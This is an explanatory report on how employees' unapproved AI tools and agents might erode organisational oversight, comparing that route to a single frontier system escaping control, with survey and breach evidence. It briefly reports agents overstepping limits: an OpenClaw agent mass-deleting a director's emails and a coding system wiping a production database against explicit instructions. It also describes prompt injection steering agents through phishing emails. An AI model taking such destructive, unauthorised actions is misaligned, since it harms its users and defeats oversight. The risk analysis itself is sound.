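# Unsanctioned AI deployment by employees as a path to loss of organisational oversight

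## The claim and the terms it depends on

Unsanctioned AI deployment is the use of AI inside an organisation without the approval its rules require. The people who do it are usually well-meaning staff trying to get their work done. In an invented but ordinary case, an analyst at an insurance company spends every Monday copying claims figures from emailed spreadsheets into a report. One weekend, without asking the IT department, she installs an AI agent (a program that can carry out tasks on a computer as well as answer questions) and connects it to her work email and the shared drive. On Monday the report is ready by nine. Within a month four colleagues have copied her set-up, and one of them lets the agent reply to brokers on its own. Their manager likes the faster reports and has not asked how the team produces them.

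Employers already worry about cases like this. The OECD's AI incident monitor entry *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (February 2026) listed Meta among the companies that had banned OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, over fears about privacy and unpredictable behaviour. Palazzolo reported in *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* that Chinese government agencies and state-owned firms had warned staff against installing OpenClaw on office devices. She also reported that an OpenClaw agent had started mass-deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a Meta director who works on making AI behave as people intend.

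The claim is that advanced AI is more likely to escape human control through a great many small, unsanctioned deployments like the analyst's than through one highly capable system at a leading developer. In the first case, the distributed route, loss of control builds up across the deployments. In the second, the single-system route, the system gets out of its developer's control and the trouble spreads from there.

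### Three different losses

People use the phrase "losing control of AI" for at least three outcomes, and the claim changes its meaning with each of them.

Organisational oversight is an organisation's ability to list the AI in use, see what that AI does, say who is responsible for it, and correct or stop it. The insurer has already lost some of this ability. Its inventory does not include the five agents, and if a broker receives a wrong figure, the firm may be unable to tell whether a person or a program wrote the email. But others still have plenty of control. The analyst can close her laptop, and the company that hosts the model can cancel her account.

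Most of the AI safety literature uses "loss of control" to mean a much graver outcome, in which AI operates outside anyone's control. No user, IT department, developer or government can then stop the system, or they can do so only by accepting enormous losses.

Finally, humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future. An uncontrolled system might cause this, but it might also happen without any system escaping, through gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces the people on whom institutions depend. Loss of control doesn't always lead to this outcome, since people might regain control of an AI system after a long and expensive struggle.

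In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they apply this definition to individuals, groups and humanity. They argue that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. An insurer that cannot account for its AI agents may still price its policies and pay its claims, and a country full of such insurers may still govern itself. A survey that finds unapproved AI in most workplaces therefore supports only a claim about organisational oversight. Claims that organisations can no longer achieve their goals, or that countries can no longer govern themselves, need separate evidence.

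Official definitions of loss of control differ, which makes it easy to slide from one outcome to another. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared several of them in *The Loss of Control Playbook* for the research organisation Apollo Research. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues point out that this has arguably happened already, when a coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in the UK, requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and the database case falls well short of that. An argument that takes its examples from the European definition and its stakes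 from the report's uses the term in two different senses.

### Shadow IT, shadow AI and agents

Shadow IT is the hardware, software and services that employees use for work without the IT department's approval. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) takes a similar definition from information systems research. *Shadow IT*, guidance published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in July 2023, instead defines it as unknown assets, meaning things in business use that the organisation has not accounted for. The two definitions differ when a manager finds out about a tool and says nothing, because the tool is still unapproved but somebody in charge knows about it. Approval is the more useful test here because tolerance by managers is part of the distributed route.

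According to the NCSC's guidance, shadow IT is rarely malicious, but it is hard to assess because "the organisation simply doesn't know" whether it is harmless or critically dangerous.

Shadow AI is the part of shadow IT that consists of AI tools, models and agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, an account of an NCSC post of September 2026, describes it the same way. Surveys find that shadow AI is common. Much of it so far has been staff pasting text into public chatbots, which is different from using agents.

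With a chatbot, a person types a question, the model returns text, and the person decides what to do with it. With an agent, software handles that last step in a loop. It sends the model a goal and a list of available tools, and the model returns text that names an action, such as opening an attachment. The software carries out the action, sends the result back to the model to get the next action, and repeats this until the task is finished. Under Canale and Soulis's working definition, an agent is software that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a web browser or the file system. A commercial coding assistant meets all three conditions, and so does a home-made script of a few dozen lines, which has no installer for an IT department to notice.

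An agent on an employee's computer also acts with that employee's access rights. It can read, send or delete whatever she can, and the firm's systems may well record its actions under her name. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, states that an agent's privileges directly determine the level of risk it can introduce. Its everyday examples of excessive access are a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Organisations that make those mistakes have at least considered what access to allow, whereas nobody in IT has set limits for an unsanctioned agent.

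An agent's access matters more because outsiders can steer the agent. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. The agencies describe phishing emails that cause an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software, and the analyst's agent reads mail from strangers all day. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC warned that an attacker who exploits an agent could gain the data, services and privileges that the agent legitimately held.

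A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the field advances. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, are publicly available. Whether a model is run by a provider or on the user's own machine affects who can intervene. A company can cut off the analyst's agent if it calls a model on that company's servers, but no provider can do so if the agent runs an open-weight model on her own laptop. Canale and Soulis note that such a model can work with no external network traffic.

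In the single-system route, control fails at the developer, while in the distributed route it fails in the many places where people use the models. The distributed route is not limited to weaker models, since an employee with a subscription can connect a frontier model to the company's files in an afternoon.

### What the experts disagree about

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Its glossary keeps the slightly stricter wording "no clear path to regaining control". Both definitions set a high bar, and the report treats current cases of AI doing something unintended as a separate problem of reliability.

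Experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are. Some researchers consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others argue that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to disagreements over what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. They think such a scenario requires three corresponding factors. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans, and a propensity to use them in that way. People must also deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do.

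In February 2026 they judged that AI showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at levels that would enable loss of control. That judgement can't be relied on for long. They reported that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, and that the length of task agents could manage had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

Unsanctioned deployment bears most directly on the environment, because employees give AI systems access and permissions that nobody has weighed. It also bears on one of the sceptics' arguments, because monitoring can only catch dangerous behaviour in systems that somebody monitors. It does not make a model more capable or give it harmful tendencies, so an advocate of the distributed route still has to explain where those come from or why the route does not need them.

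One way to do without them is through what the literature calls passive loss of control. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described passive scenarios, in which people delegate important decisions to AI whose workings are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, and active ones, in which the AI behaves in ways that undermine control. The 2026 edition's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind. The distributed route could take either form, so the expert disagreement in that chapter does not settle how likely the route is.

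### The distributed route as a chain of conditions

For the analyst's five agents to be the start of something catastrophic, a series of things has to be true:

1. Staff in a great many organisations put AI to work without approval.
2. Managers who know or suspect this let it continue.
3. The tools in use shift from chatbots to agents, and the agents spread from desk to desk.
4. Organisations fail to detect the agents, or detect them and fail to stop them.
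5. Many deployments fail together, because they share a fault or act on one another.
6. The resulting harm is beyond anyone's power to reverse.

If the first four conditions hold, organisations have lost oversight of their AI, but loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues use the term, requires all six.

Each link can hold while the next one fails. For example, widespread shadow AI had not yet led to the spread of agents at the Australian critical infrastructure operators studied in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026). The study is based on interviews with 32 senior people at 27 operators of communications, energy and water services, held between December 2025 and April 2026. Only one organisation reported no shadow AI, and it credited early and thorough blocking of unapproved tools. The rest described shadow AI as common, but the use they described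 was people typing into public chatbots. The researchers found no evidence of agents or of AI in safety-critical work, and no major incidents.

The finding is better evidence that unapproved use was widespread than that unapproved agents were absent. Senior managers can report only what they see, and the researchers accept that their sample may under-represent what happens on the front line. Some participants also said that the users included administrators with elevated permissions. If those administrators start using agents, the agents will have elevated permissions too.

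A firm could be unaware of fifty failing agents and still not collapse, if they fail in unrelated ways at different times and each does a little damage. A common cause could make the agents fail together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying agents across organisations, describes many agents running from a single specification, so that one flaw repeats identically in all of them. A workforce of people who think independently has no equivalent. Even with a shared flaw, something has to trigger it in many places at around the same time.

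Linked failures can also be reversible. If a thousand agents each delete an inbox on the same morning, backups may restore most of the inboxes. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns against relying too heavily on such recovery, because emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work well for agents and some of their actions are irreversible.

The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first link, times that of the second given the first, and so on. If each of six links has an 80 per cent chance of holding given the earlier ones, the chain holds about 26 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent each, the figure is under 2 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, and the method has a known weakness, since splitting almost any event into enough steps and treating them as independent makes it look improbable. The links here are probably not independent. A manager who is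 pleased with the results has little reason to pay for a search for their source, so tolerance makes detection less likely. The single-system route is also a chain, so its probability should be calculated in the same way.

### What a comparison has to measure

Comparing the routes requires assessing the likelihood, severity, warning time and reversibility of the same outcome for each. The near-certainty that some firms will lose track of their agents is not comparable with the chance that a frontier system escapes and cannot be stopped, because the outcomes differ.

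Likelihood has to refer to the whole route, from unsanctioned deployment to loss of organisational oversight, over a fixed period. With millions of deployments, some will almost certainly fail, but it is uncertain whether enough will fail together to cause that loss.

Stix and colleagues offer a usable measure of severity, based on how many people an event affects and how badly. They pair it with persistence, the difficulty of interrupting the harm once it has begun. From 130 works they drew 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough for a cost estimate, and they sorted outcomes into three degrees. A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. These degrees are helpful, but the underlying graph is less so for this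 purpose, because it uses one economic estimate per scenario for both severity and persistence and so cannot distinguish a brief disaster from a mild harm that never ends. The graph also leaves out human disempowerment as too uncertain, although this is one of the outcomes the distributed route might lead to.

Warning time is the interval between the first recognisable sign and the last moment when people could still act. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) records a distinction between decisive loss of control, which is an overt and quick takeover, and accumulative loss of control, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until something triggers it. Slow accumulation allows more time, but whether it gives more warning depends on somebody collecting the small failures and seeing a pattern in them. Staff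 who expect blame for using an unapproved tool have a reason not to report its failures.

Reversibility covers both stopping the system and repairing what it has done. Stix and colleagues define persistence as concerning only whether the system can be stopped. They compare stopping it to halting a row of dominoes partway, without standing the fallen ones back up. The insurer could remove all five agents in an afternoon, but it could not recall a customer's medical file that one of them had emailed to a stranger.

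## How common unsanctioned AI is at work and what harm it has done

The distributed route begins with many employees using AI at work without approval. Most of the evidence for this comes from surveys in which employees report their own behaviour. A company that sells software or advice backed each of the four surveys below, either alone or with a university.

### What employees admit

Microsoft and LinkedIn's *2024 Work Trend Index Annual Report*, published in May 2024, is now mainly of historical interest, although researchers were still quoting it in 2026. At the time of publication, 46 per cent of the people using generative AI at work had started less than six months earlier. Microsoft owns LinkedIn and sells Copilot, an AI assistant for office work.

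*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, reports a larger survey led by Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey of Melbourne Business School. The survey covered more than 48,000 members of the general public in 47 countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The findings about work come from a smaller group of more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page.

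The most recent figures are in Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026). Okta sells software that controls which people and programs can log in to a company's systems. It commissioned the research firm Apprize360 to survey 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers, people who mainly handle information in their jobs. BetaNews' *Organizations struggle to manage AI and SaaS use safely* describes a survey on the same subject by 1Password, which sells password managers.

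| Survey | People who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and LinkedIn, published May 2024 | 31,000 people in 31 countries | Whether their organisation provided the AI tools they used at work | 78% of AI users brought their own |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, November 2024 to January 2025 | More than 32,000 workers in 47 countries | Whether they had used AI against their employer's policies, and whether they had hidden their use | 44% had broken policies and 61% had hidden their use |
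| Okta, March 2026 | 492 knowledge workers in seven countries, all recent AI users | Whether they had ever used an AI tool for work without explicit approval from IT or security | 52% had done so, 24% regularly |
| 1Password, in BetaNews | 5,200 desk-based knowledge workers in six countries | Whether they followed their employer's AI policies | 33% did not always follow them |

### Shares of users and shares of workers

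Microsoft and LinkedIn found that 75 per cent of knowledge workers used AI at work and that 78 per cent of those users brought their own tools. This means about 58 per cent of knowledge workers brought their own AI tools. That is still a majority, but it is 20 points lower than the figure people usually quote, and it excludes people in other kinds of work. The 78 per cent is easy to mistake for a share of all workers, especially because a chart caption in the report describes the figures for each age group (73 to 85 per cent) as shares of "survey respondents". The text makes clear that the overall figure refers to AI users.

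Canale and Soulis, citing the Melbourne study in their paper on detecting agents, say that 44 per cent of employees broke policies and 61 per cent hid their AI use. The 61 per cent cannot be a share of all employees, because only 58 per cent intentionally use AI at work. As a share of users, it comes to about 35 per cent of employees. If the 44 per cent is also a share of users, about a quarter of employees admitted to breaking a policy. Melbourne Business School reports that only a third of employees use AI at work weekly or daily.

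Okta included only people who had worked with AI in the previous three months, so its 52 per cent is also a share of AI users. It asked whether people had "ever" used an unapproved tool, which groups someone who tried a chatbot once, two years earlier, with someone who relies on one every day. The 24 per cent who reported regular use matter more for the distributed route, because a single experiment leaves little for an organisation to lose track of.

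### Tools that nobody provided and tools that somebody forbade

Employees can bring their own AI tools to work without breaking their organisation's rules, so doing so is not necessarily unsanctioned deployment. A designer whose manager pays for her ChatGPT subscription might tell Microsoft and LinkedIn's researchers that her organisation had not provided the tool. A freelancer's assistant in a two-person firm with no rules about software certainly would.

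Only 40 per cent of respondents in the Melbourne study reported that their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study* (2025). AI use at the other workplaces can still break general rules, such as those on customer data or a requirement that IT approve all software. But an employee who has never seen an AI policy may not know whether she needs permission.

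The Melbourne question, about contravening policies, comes closer to measuring rule-breaking, but it also covers breaches involving approved tools, such as giving the company's own chatbot a file that it should not receive. One manager whom Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed in Australia described staff using approved technology, with data they had permission to see, in ways that nobody had assessed. An inventory of unapproved tools would miss such use, though a survey about breaking policies would count it.

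Okta's wording fits the definition best because it refers to approval. But accurate answers depend on employees knowing what their employer has approved, and 57 per cent of workers in the same survey found their organisation's AI policies unclear, hard to find or non-existent. Okta also specified approval by the IT or security team, so a line manager's approval would not count.

The survey figures are closer together than they first appear, once we account for which respondents each percentage covers and how the questions were worded. Probably between a quarter and a half of knowledge workers have used AI against their employer's rules at some time, and a smaller share do so regularly. This estimate is rough because the surveys measured different things, but it is enough to support the first condition of the distributed route, which requires only that the practice be common.

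### Why vendors' figures run high

A vendor can get a high figure for unsanctioned AI use without falsifying anything, by recruiting people who already use AI, choosing a question that counts even the slightest lapse, and publicising the largest percentage. Okta did the first two, and its first recommendation is to find hidden AI with tools such as its own Shadow AI Agent Discovery.

Okta reports that among workers who use unapproved AI tools, 54 per cent share internal messages and emails, 39 per cent share confidential company documents and more than 20 per cent share login credentials. The survey question covered sharing information with any AI tool in the previous six months, and Okta then limited the answers to people who had used unapproved tools. A worker who once tried an unapproved chatbot, and who pastes emails into her employer's licensed assistant every day, would be among the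 54 per cent. The figures therefore do not show how much data went into unapproved tools.

The survey also cannot show how many workers use AI agents. Sixty-eight per cent reported using them, but Okta gave Microsoft Copilot as an example of an agent, and many people use Copilot as a chatbot.

Okta also contrasts the 52 per cent of workers who had used unapproved tools with the 90 per cent of executives who were confident in their organisation's visibility into AI. Both figures can be accurate, though some of that confidence is surely misplaced. An executive whose monitoring software lists 400 employees using unapproved chatbots has good visibility despite a great deal of unsanctioned use. Confidence also varies widely between surveys. In the same Okta study, 95 per cent of executives were confident that their organisation could detect AI acting outside its intended scope. In a separate Okta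 poll in Australia, covered by IT Brief Australia, 18 per cent were confident of this, and 22 per cent did not monitor agents' activity at all. Differences in who answered and how Okta worded the question probably explain much of that gap.

The differences between countries are large as well. Okta found unapproved use among 67 per cent of workers in the United States, 55 per cent in Britain, 32 per cent in Germany and 31 per cent in France. Only a tenth of the respondents were French, or about 49 workers if the French share was the same among workers as among executives. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 percentage points. The American and French figures are far enough apart that some real difference is likely. The global average depends heavily on which countries Okta chose.

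Concealment lowers survey figures, because some people who hide their AI use from a manager will also hide it from a pollster. More than half of the AI users in Microsoft and LinkedIn's survey were reluctant to admit using AI for their most important tasks. Nobody has measured how much this offsets the vendors' tendency to overstate, so commercial figures are not necessarily upper limits.

### Chatbots at the utilities and agent connectors on developers' computers

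Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, who work at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, and had no product to sell, found shadow AI at 26 of the 27 water, energy and communications operators they interviewed. One participant estimated that "close to 80 or 90%" of people were using it.

The figure of 26 is the number of organisations, and a few employees with ChatGPT on their phones are enough for a company to be included, so it is compatible with almost any share of staff using unsanctioned AI. In the interviews, participants said that employees had begun using public chatbots before their employers wrote any policy, and that some continued after the employer supplied an approved alternative, usually Copilot.

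None of the participants reported unsanctioned agents. One described the use at his organisation as "just chat", and another had not seen any of the platforms people use to build agents. At first, this seems to conflict with measurements from developers' machines. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's scan of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8 per cent of developers had at least one MCP server installed and 43 per cent were running two or more AI coding environments. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that gives an agent access to a tool such as a database or a web browser.

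The two findings concern different people. Programmers took up agents early, and Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools in which software development accounted for 90 per cent of MCP server downloads. A water company employs few programmers. If one with 1,000 staff has 20 programmers and half of them have installed a connector, that is ten people, or one per cent of the workforce, and an executive could easily be unaware of the connectors.

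They also rest on different kinds of evidence. The vendor looked at what was on the machines, while the researchers in Australia asked managers what they had noticed. Canale and Soulis quote a review of 107 studies of shadow IT which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate its extent. One of the Australian participants said that staff were building their own systems to search internal documents and pass the results to a language model, and that management heard about these systems only when the builders wanted to share them. An employee who built an agent and kept it to herself would have gone unnoticed. Developers at some of the organisations had installed tools or set up models before asking for approval.

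The scan also has weaknesses as evidence of unsanctioned agents. An installed connector shows that a developer has prepared a computer for an agent, but the agent may rarely run. The employer may also have approved it, since many companies buy coding agents for their programmers. The vendor found MCP servers outside companies' central inventories, but the 50.8 per cent figure covers all the servers it found, whether approved or not.

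Both findings can therefore be true. Agents were probably common among programmers and rare among other staff at the utilities, where the people in charge could not easily see the exceptions. Neither finding gives the share of organisations where unapproved agents are running with access to important systems, which is the figure most needed to assess the distributed route. The Australian interviews also ended in April 2026, so they don't cover anything staff have installed since.

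### Leaks at Samsung, the utilities and a bank

Most of the recorded harm consists of information leaks. Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, as Canale and Soulis recount. Text pasted into such a chatbot goes to the provider's servers, where the employer cannot delete it, so a ban can only prevent further uploads.

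The Australian operators reported incidents of the same kind. Employees uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets, submissions to regulators and internal surveys to tools such as ChatGPT. At one organisation, staff breached privacy by sharing programming files that contained personal information. At another, data loss prevention software, which flags sensitive material that appears to be leaving the company, raised more than 1,300 alerts in a single month. An alert does not mean that a breach occurred, and many will have been harmless, but the number suggests that employees often came close to one.

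Participants mostly played these incidents down. One called them "real benign stuff", and another said the material included no customer data, though the company would still have preferred to keep it out of an outside tool. They attributed the uploads to ignorance or good intentions and had found no malice. Some added that their most sensitive systems were tightly controlled by a few well-trained people. These managers were also responsible for preventing the incidents, so they had some reason to judge them leniently. But at least one organisation acted in line with this assessment, deciding that it had not seen enough risk to justify a blanket ban.

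CB Financial Services' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes a better-documented case at the company's small Pennsylvania bank, Community Bank. On 5 May 2026 the bank learned that someone had used an unauthorised AI application to handle customer information, including names, dates of birth and social security numbers. Two days later the company judged the incident to be material, meaning important to investors. It filed the report with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 11 May, as listed companies must do for cybersecurity incidents they judge to be material.

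*Why banks can't policy their way out of shadow AI* (Tearsheet, 2026) reports that an employee uploaded the file while preparing a presentation, using a personal account on a personal device, although the bank already offered an approved AI tool. The bank said it had reached the vendor before a model could train on the data, according to *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* (Pape, 2026). Tearsheet adds that the vendor deleted the data in time.

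The incident was less serious than the word "material" suggests. The company called it material because of the volume and sensitivity of the information involved. In the same notice, it reported no disruption to operations, customer accounts, payments or core computer systems, and said it expected no material effect on its finances. But the outcome depended on the bank finding out quickly and the vendor co-operating, and neither is certain when an employee uses her own account on her own device.

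The incident also had little to do with AI itself. The customers would have faced much the same exposure if the employee had sent the file to an unapproved website for making slides. The harm depended on the content of the file, so a weaker model would have made no difference. The same applies to Samsung's source code and the Australian engineering drawings. These cases show that employees will take sensitive data outside their employer's control to get a task done. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when an AI system acts on its own.

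### What IBM's breach data can support

IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report is the largest regular collection of figures on the subject. The research firm Ponemon Institute gathers the data, and for the July 2026 edition it conducted 3,558 interviews about breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a critical reading of the report, records that the share of incidents involving shadow AI rose to 43 per cent, from 20 per cent in the previous edition. These breaches cost an average of $5.39 million, up from $4.63 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

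Every organisation in the sample had already suffered a breach, so the 43 per cent figure does not measure how often unsanctioned AI causes one. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 companies have a breach in a given year. If unsanctioned AI plays a part in 43 per cent of them, about 22 companies, or roughly 2 per cent of the total, have a breach involving it. If 200 companies have a breach, the number rises to 86, or nearly 9 per cent. IBM's data are consistent with either case. To find out whether unsanctioned AI makes a breach more likely, researchers would also need to study companies that had not suffered one and compare how much unsanctioned AI the two groups had.

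The increase from 20 to 43 per cent is large enough that some of it is probably real. But Ponemon draws a new sample of companies each year and does not choose them at random. ComplexDiscovery notes that margins of error do not apply to non-random samples. Respondents may also have become more likely to call an incident shadow AI as the term became familiar.

The extra cost also has more than one possible explanation. If shadow AI breaches made up 43 per cent of the total and cost $5.39 million on average, the remaining breaches must have averaged about $4.69 million, or some $700,000 less. Canale and Soulis report that in the 2025 edition, organisations with high levels of shadow AI paid $670,000 more per breach. Unapproved AI may be responsible, for example because investigators take longer to trace data that has gone to an unknown provider. But large companies tend to have both costlier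 breaches and more staff using unapproved tools, and companies that lose track of their AI may be careless about security in general. The data show an association but cannot separate these causes. Another reason for caution is that IBM sells the kind of security products that the report's findings favour.

Respondents reported more serious consequences than those at the Australian operators. Of the shadow AI incidents, 49 per cent led to the loss or compromise of data, 42 per cent disrupted operations and 35 per cent damaged the organisation's reputation. In about one case in five, the organisation paid a regulatory fine. A sample of breached organisations will contain more bad outcomes than a sample of ordinary ones, so these results are consistent with the milder Australian record. The disruptions to operations show that the damage can extend beyond leaks, although the figure does not show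 how long they lasted.

People sometimes introduce errors when they repeat such figures. In ComplexDiscovery's reading, 68 per cent of all breached organisations lacked an AI governance policy, and nearly half of those were developing one. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, applies the same 68 per cent to organisations that had suffered an AI-related incident, a much smaller group. The mistake makes missing policies look more closely tied to AI incidents than the data support.

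Okta's survey also found that 58 per cent of executives reported an AI-related security issue or close call in the previous year. The figure is of little use for judging severity because it combines real incidents with near misses, and problems with approved AI with those caused by unapproved AI.

### Approved AI fails too

Approval does not guarantee safety. In March 2026, Meta had an incident with an approved in-house agent. This was separate from the incident in which an OpenClaw agent deleted a Meta director's emails. When an approved agent fails, the organisation at least knows that the agent exists and who is responsible for it, but approval does not stop the agent from acting on a bad instruction or using access it should never have had.

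According to IBM, 21 per cent of the breached organisations had a security incident involving an AI model or application, a category that includes approved tools. Of those organisations, 92 per cent lacked proper controls on who could use the AI. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), many of the incidents began with familiar weaknesses in the surrounding systems, such as badly configured cloud services, and had little to do with the choice of model.

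This affects how much of the harm to blame on the lack of approval. The lack of approval accounts for all the harm from a shadow AI incident only if the employee would otherwise have used no AI. If she would have used an approved tool for the same task, it accounts only for the harm beyond what that tool would have caused. In the bank's case that difference was probably large, because an approved tool would presumably have kept the file with a vendor under contract. For a badly designed agent it might be small. None of the surveys or breach figures measures this difference.

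### How severe the harm has been, and how much is missing

The harm in the named cases was limited, and people could contain it. Samsung and the Australian operators lost control of some documents, and the bank was able to get its file deleted. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, these cases are deviations, the mildest of three degrees. No AI system in them resisted correction or kept running after people tried to stop it. The evidence therefore shows a loss of organisational oversight, but only fairly modest damage. None of the cases reached the later conditions in the distributed route, in which many deployments fail together and nobody can undo the result.

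The record of harm is incomplete, and some kinds of harm are more likely to be missing from it than others. Data loss prevention software detects files leaving the company, but not wrong figures entering a report. If the insurance analyst's agent misreads a spreadsheet and her firm sets aside too little money for claims, the software raises no alert, and months later the shortfall may look like an ordinary mistake. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 54 per cent of people had experienced or observed inaccurate results from AI, compared with 41 per cent for a loss of privacy or intellectual property. Those answers cover all uses of AI, not only those at work, and the respondents may have had trivial errors in mind. They still suggest that a record made up almost entirely of leaks leaves out a common kind of failure.

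Disclosure rules add to the imbalance. The public knows about the Community Bank leak because the bank's parent company is listed on the stock market and judged the incident material, so it had to file a notice. A listed company that considered a leak immaterial would not have had to file one. Neither would a privately owned firm, although other laws might have required it to inform its customers. The Australian managers spoke to researchers who had promised them anonymity.

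An organisation can disclose an incident only after somebody discovers it and connects it to an unapproved tool, and employees who hide their use of AI have good reason not to help. Only 29 per cent of the organisations in IBM's sample regularly audited for unsanctioned AI, so many of the others may have been unable to tell whether it played a part in their breach. That would make the 43 per cent figure too low. The figure could also be too high if some respondents guessed, and ComplexDiscovery warns that the study's design makes it impossible to determine the direction or size of the bias.

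Under-reporting is a weaker explanation for the absence of very large failures. A company can keep quiet about a leaked spreadsheet, but not about a bank that stops making payments or a city that loses its water supply. It is therefore more reassuring that the Australian operators reported no major incident than that they reported no small ones. However, even if customers noticed an outage within minutes, investigators might never trace it to an agent that appears in no inventory and acts under an employee's name.

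## Why employees get round technology rules and why managers allow it

Employees got round technology rules long before they had AI, and researchers have studied this in hospitals, factories and offices. Their findings are relevant to the first two conditions of the distributed route, that many staff use AI without approval and that managers who know about it let it continue.

### From an obstacle to a workaround

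*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) draws on more than 300 articles to explain how people arrive at workarounds. It defines a workaround broadly, as any goal-driven change people make to an existing way of working to overcome or avoid something they see as holding them back. The obstacle can be a broken scanner, a rule or a manager's expectation, and the goal can be the organisation's or purely personal. A nurse who treats an emergency patient before a doctor has given a formal order fits the definition, and so does a doctor who fudges a diagnosis code to earn a higher fee. Unintended slips and accidents don't fit.

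Alter lists four preconditions for a workaround. There must be an existing process or policy, someone with a goal connected to it, and something that person might see as an obstacle. The person must also be able to imagine an alternative and carry it out.

The insurance analyst who automated her Monday report meets all four conditions. In Alter's sequence, she first perceives a need, because copying figures takes her whole morning and her manager wants the report sooner. She then thinks of possible workarounds, such as writing a small program inside her spreadsheet or installing an AI agent. She compares their benefits, drawbacks and risks with those of waiting for the IT department to supply something, and considers how likely anyone is to notice and whether she would be doing anything wrong. IT might take months and she can't program, so she chooses the agent, which will take a weekend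 to set up. Some of the consequences are local, such as a report that is ready by nine. Others affect more people, as when a wrong figure enters another department's calculations.

The employee acts on the benefits and drawbacks she perceives, and she can judge some much better than others. She does the task every week, so she can estimate the hours she will save. But she can't reliably estimate the chance that a hidden instruction in a broker's email will make the agent send out claims files, and most of the harm would fall on the insurer and its customers. Her choice can therefore be reasonable for her but bad for the firm. Alter adds that workarounds are more likely to create new problems when their designers don't understand the reasons for the existing procedure.

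AI probably makes the biggest difference to the fourth precondition. Ten years ago an analyst with the same idea would have needed a programmer, and the idea would usually have gone no further. Now she can describe the task to an AI tool in ordinary English. One of the questions Alter listed as ones his theory might help with was when software might design and perform workarounds autonomously.

The theory explains how workarounds come about, but not how often people choose them. Alter revised it repeatedly to fit the examples he had collected, and he acknowledges that he found no accounts of workarounds that people considered but never tried. An analyst who considers installing an agent but decides against it leaves no record for researchers to find.

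### Skipped barcode checks in Dutch hospitals

To estimate how often people break a rule, and under what conditions, researchers must also watch people who follow it. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) reports a study that did this at four Dutch hospitals. Before giving a medicine, a nurse was supposed to scan the barcodes on the package and the patient's wristband so that a computer could check both against the prescription. Between 2014 and 2016, three trained pharmacy students accompanied nurses on their rounds and compared the nurses' actions with the hospital's procedures. The nurses knew they were being watched but not exactly what the students were recording.

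The students watched 272 nurses give medicines 5,793 times and saw at least one workaround in 62.7 per cent of cases. The most common workarounds, 36 per cent of the total, were departures from the basic procedure, such as not scanning at all. Another 28 per cent involved the patient's barcode, often because the patient had no wristband. The overall figure therefore includes cases where the nurse could not have followed the procedure.

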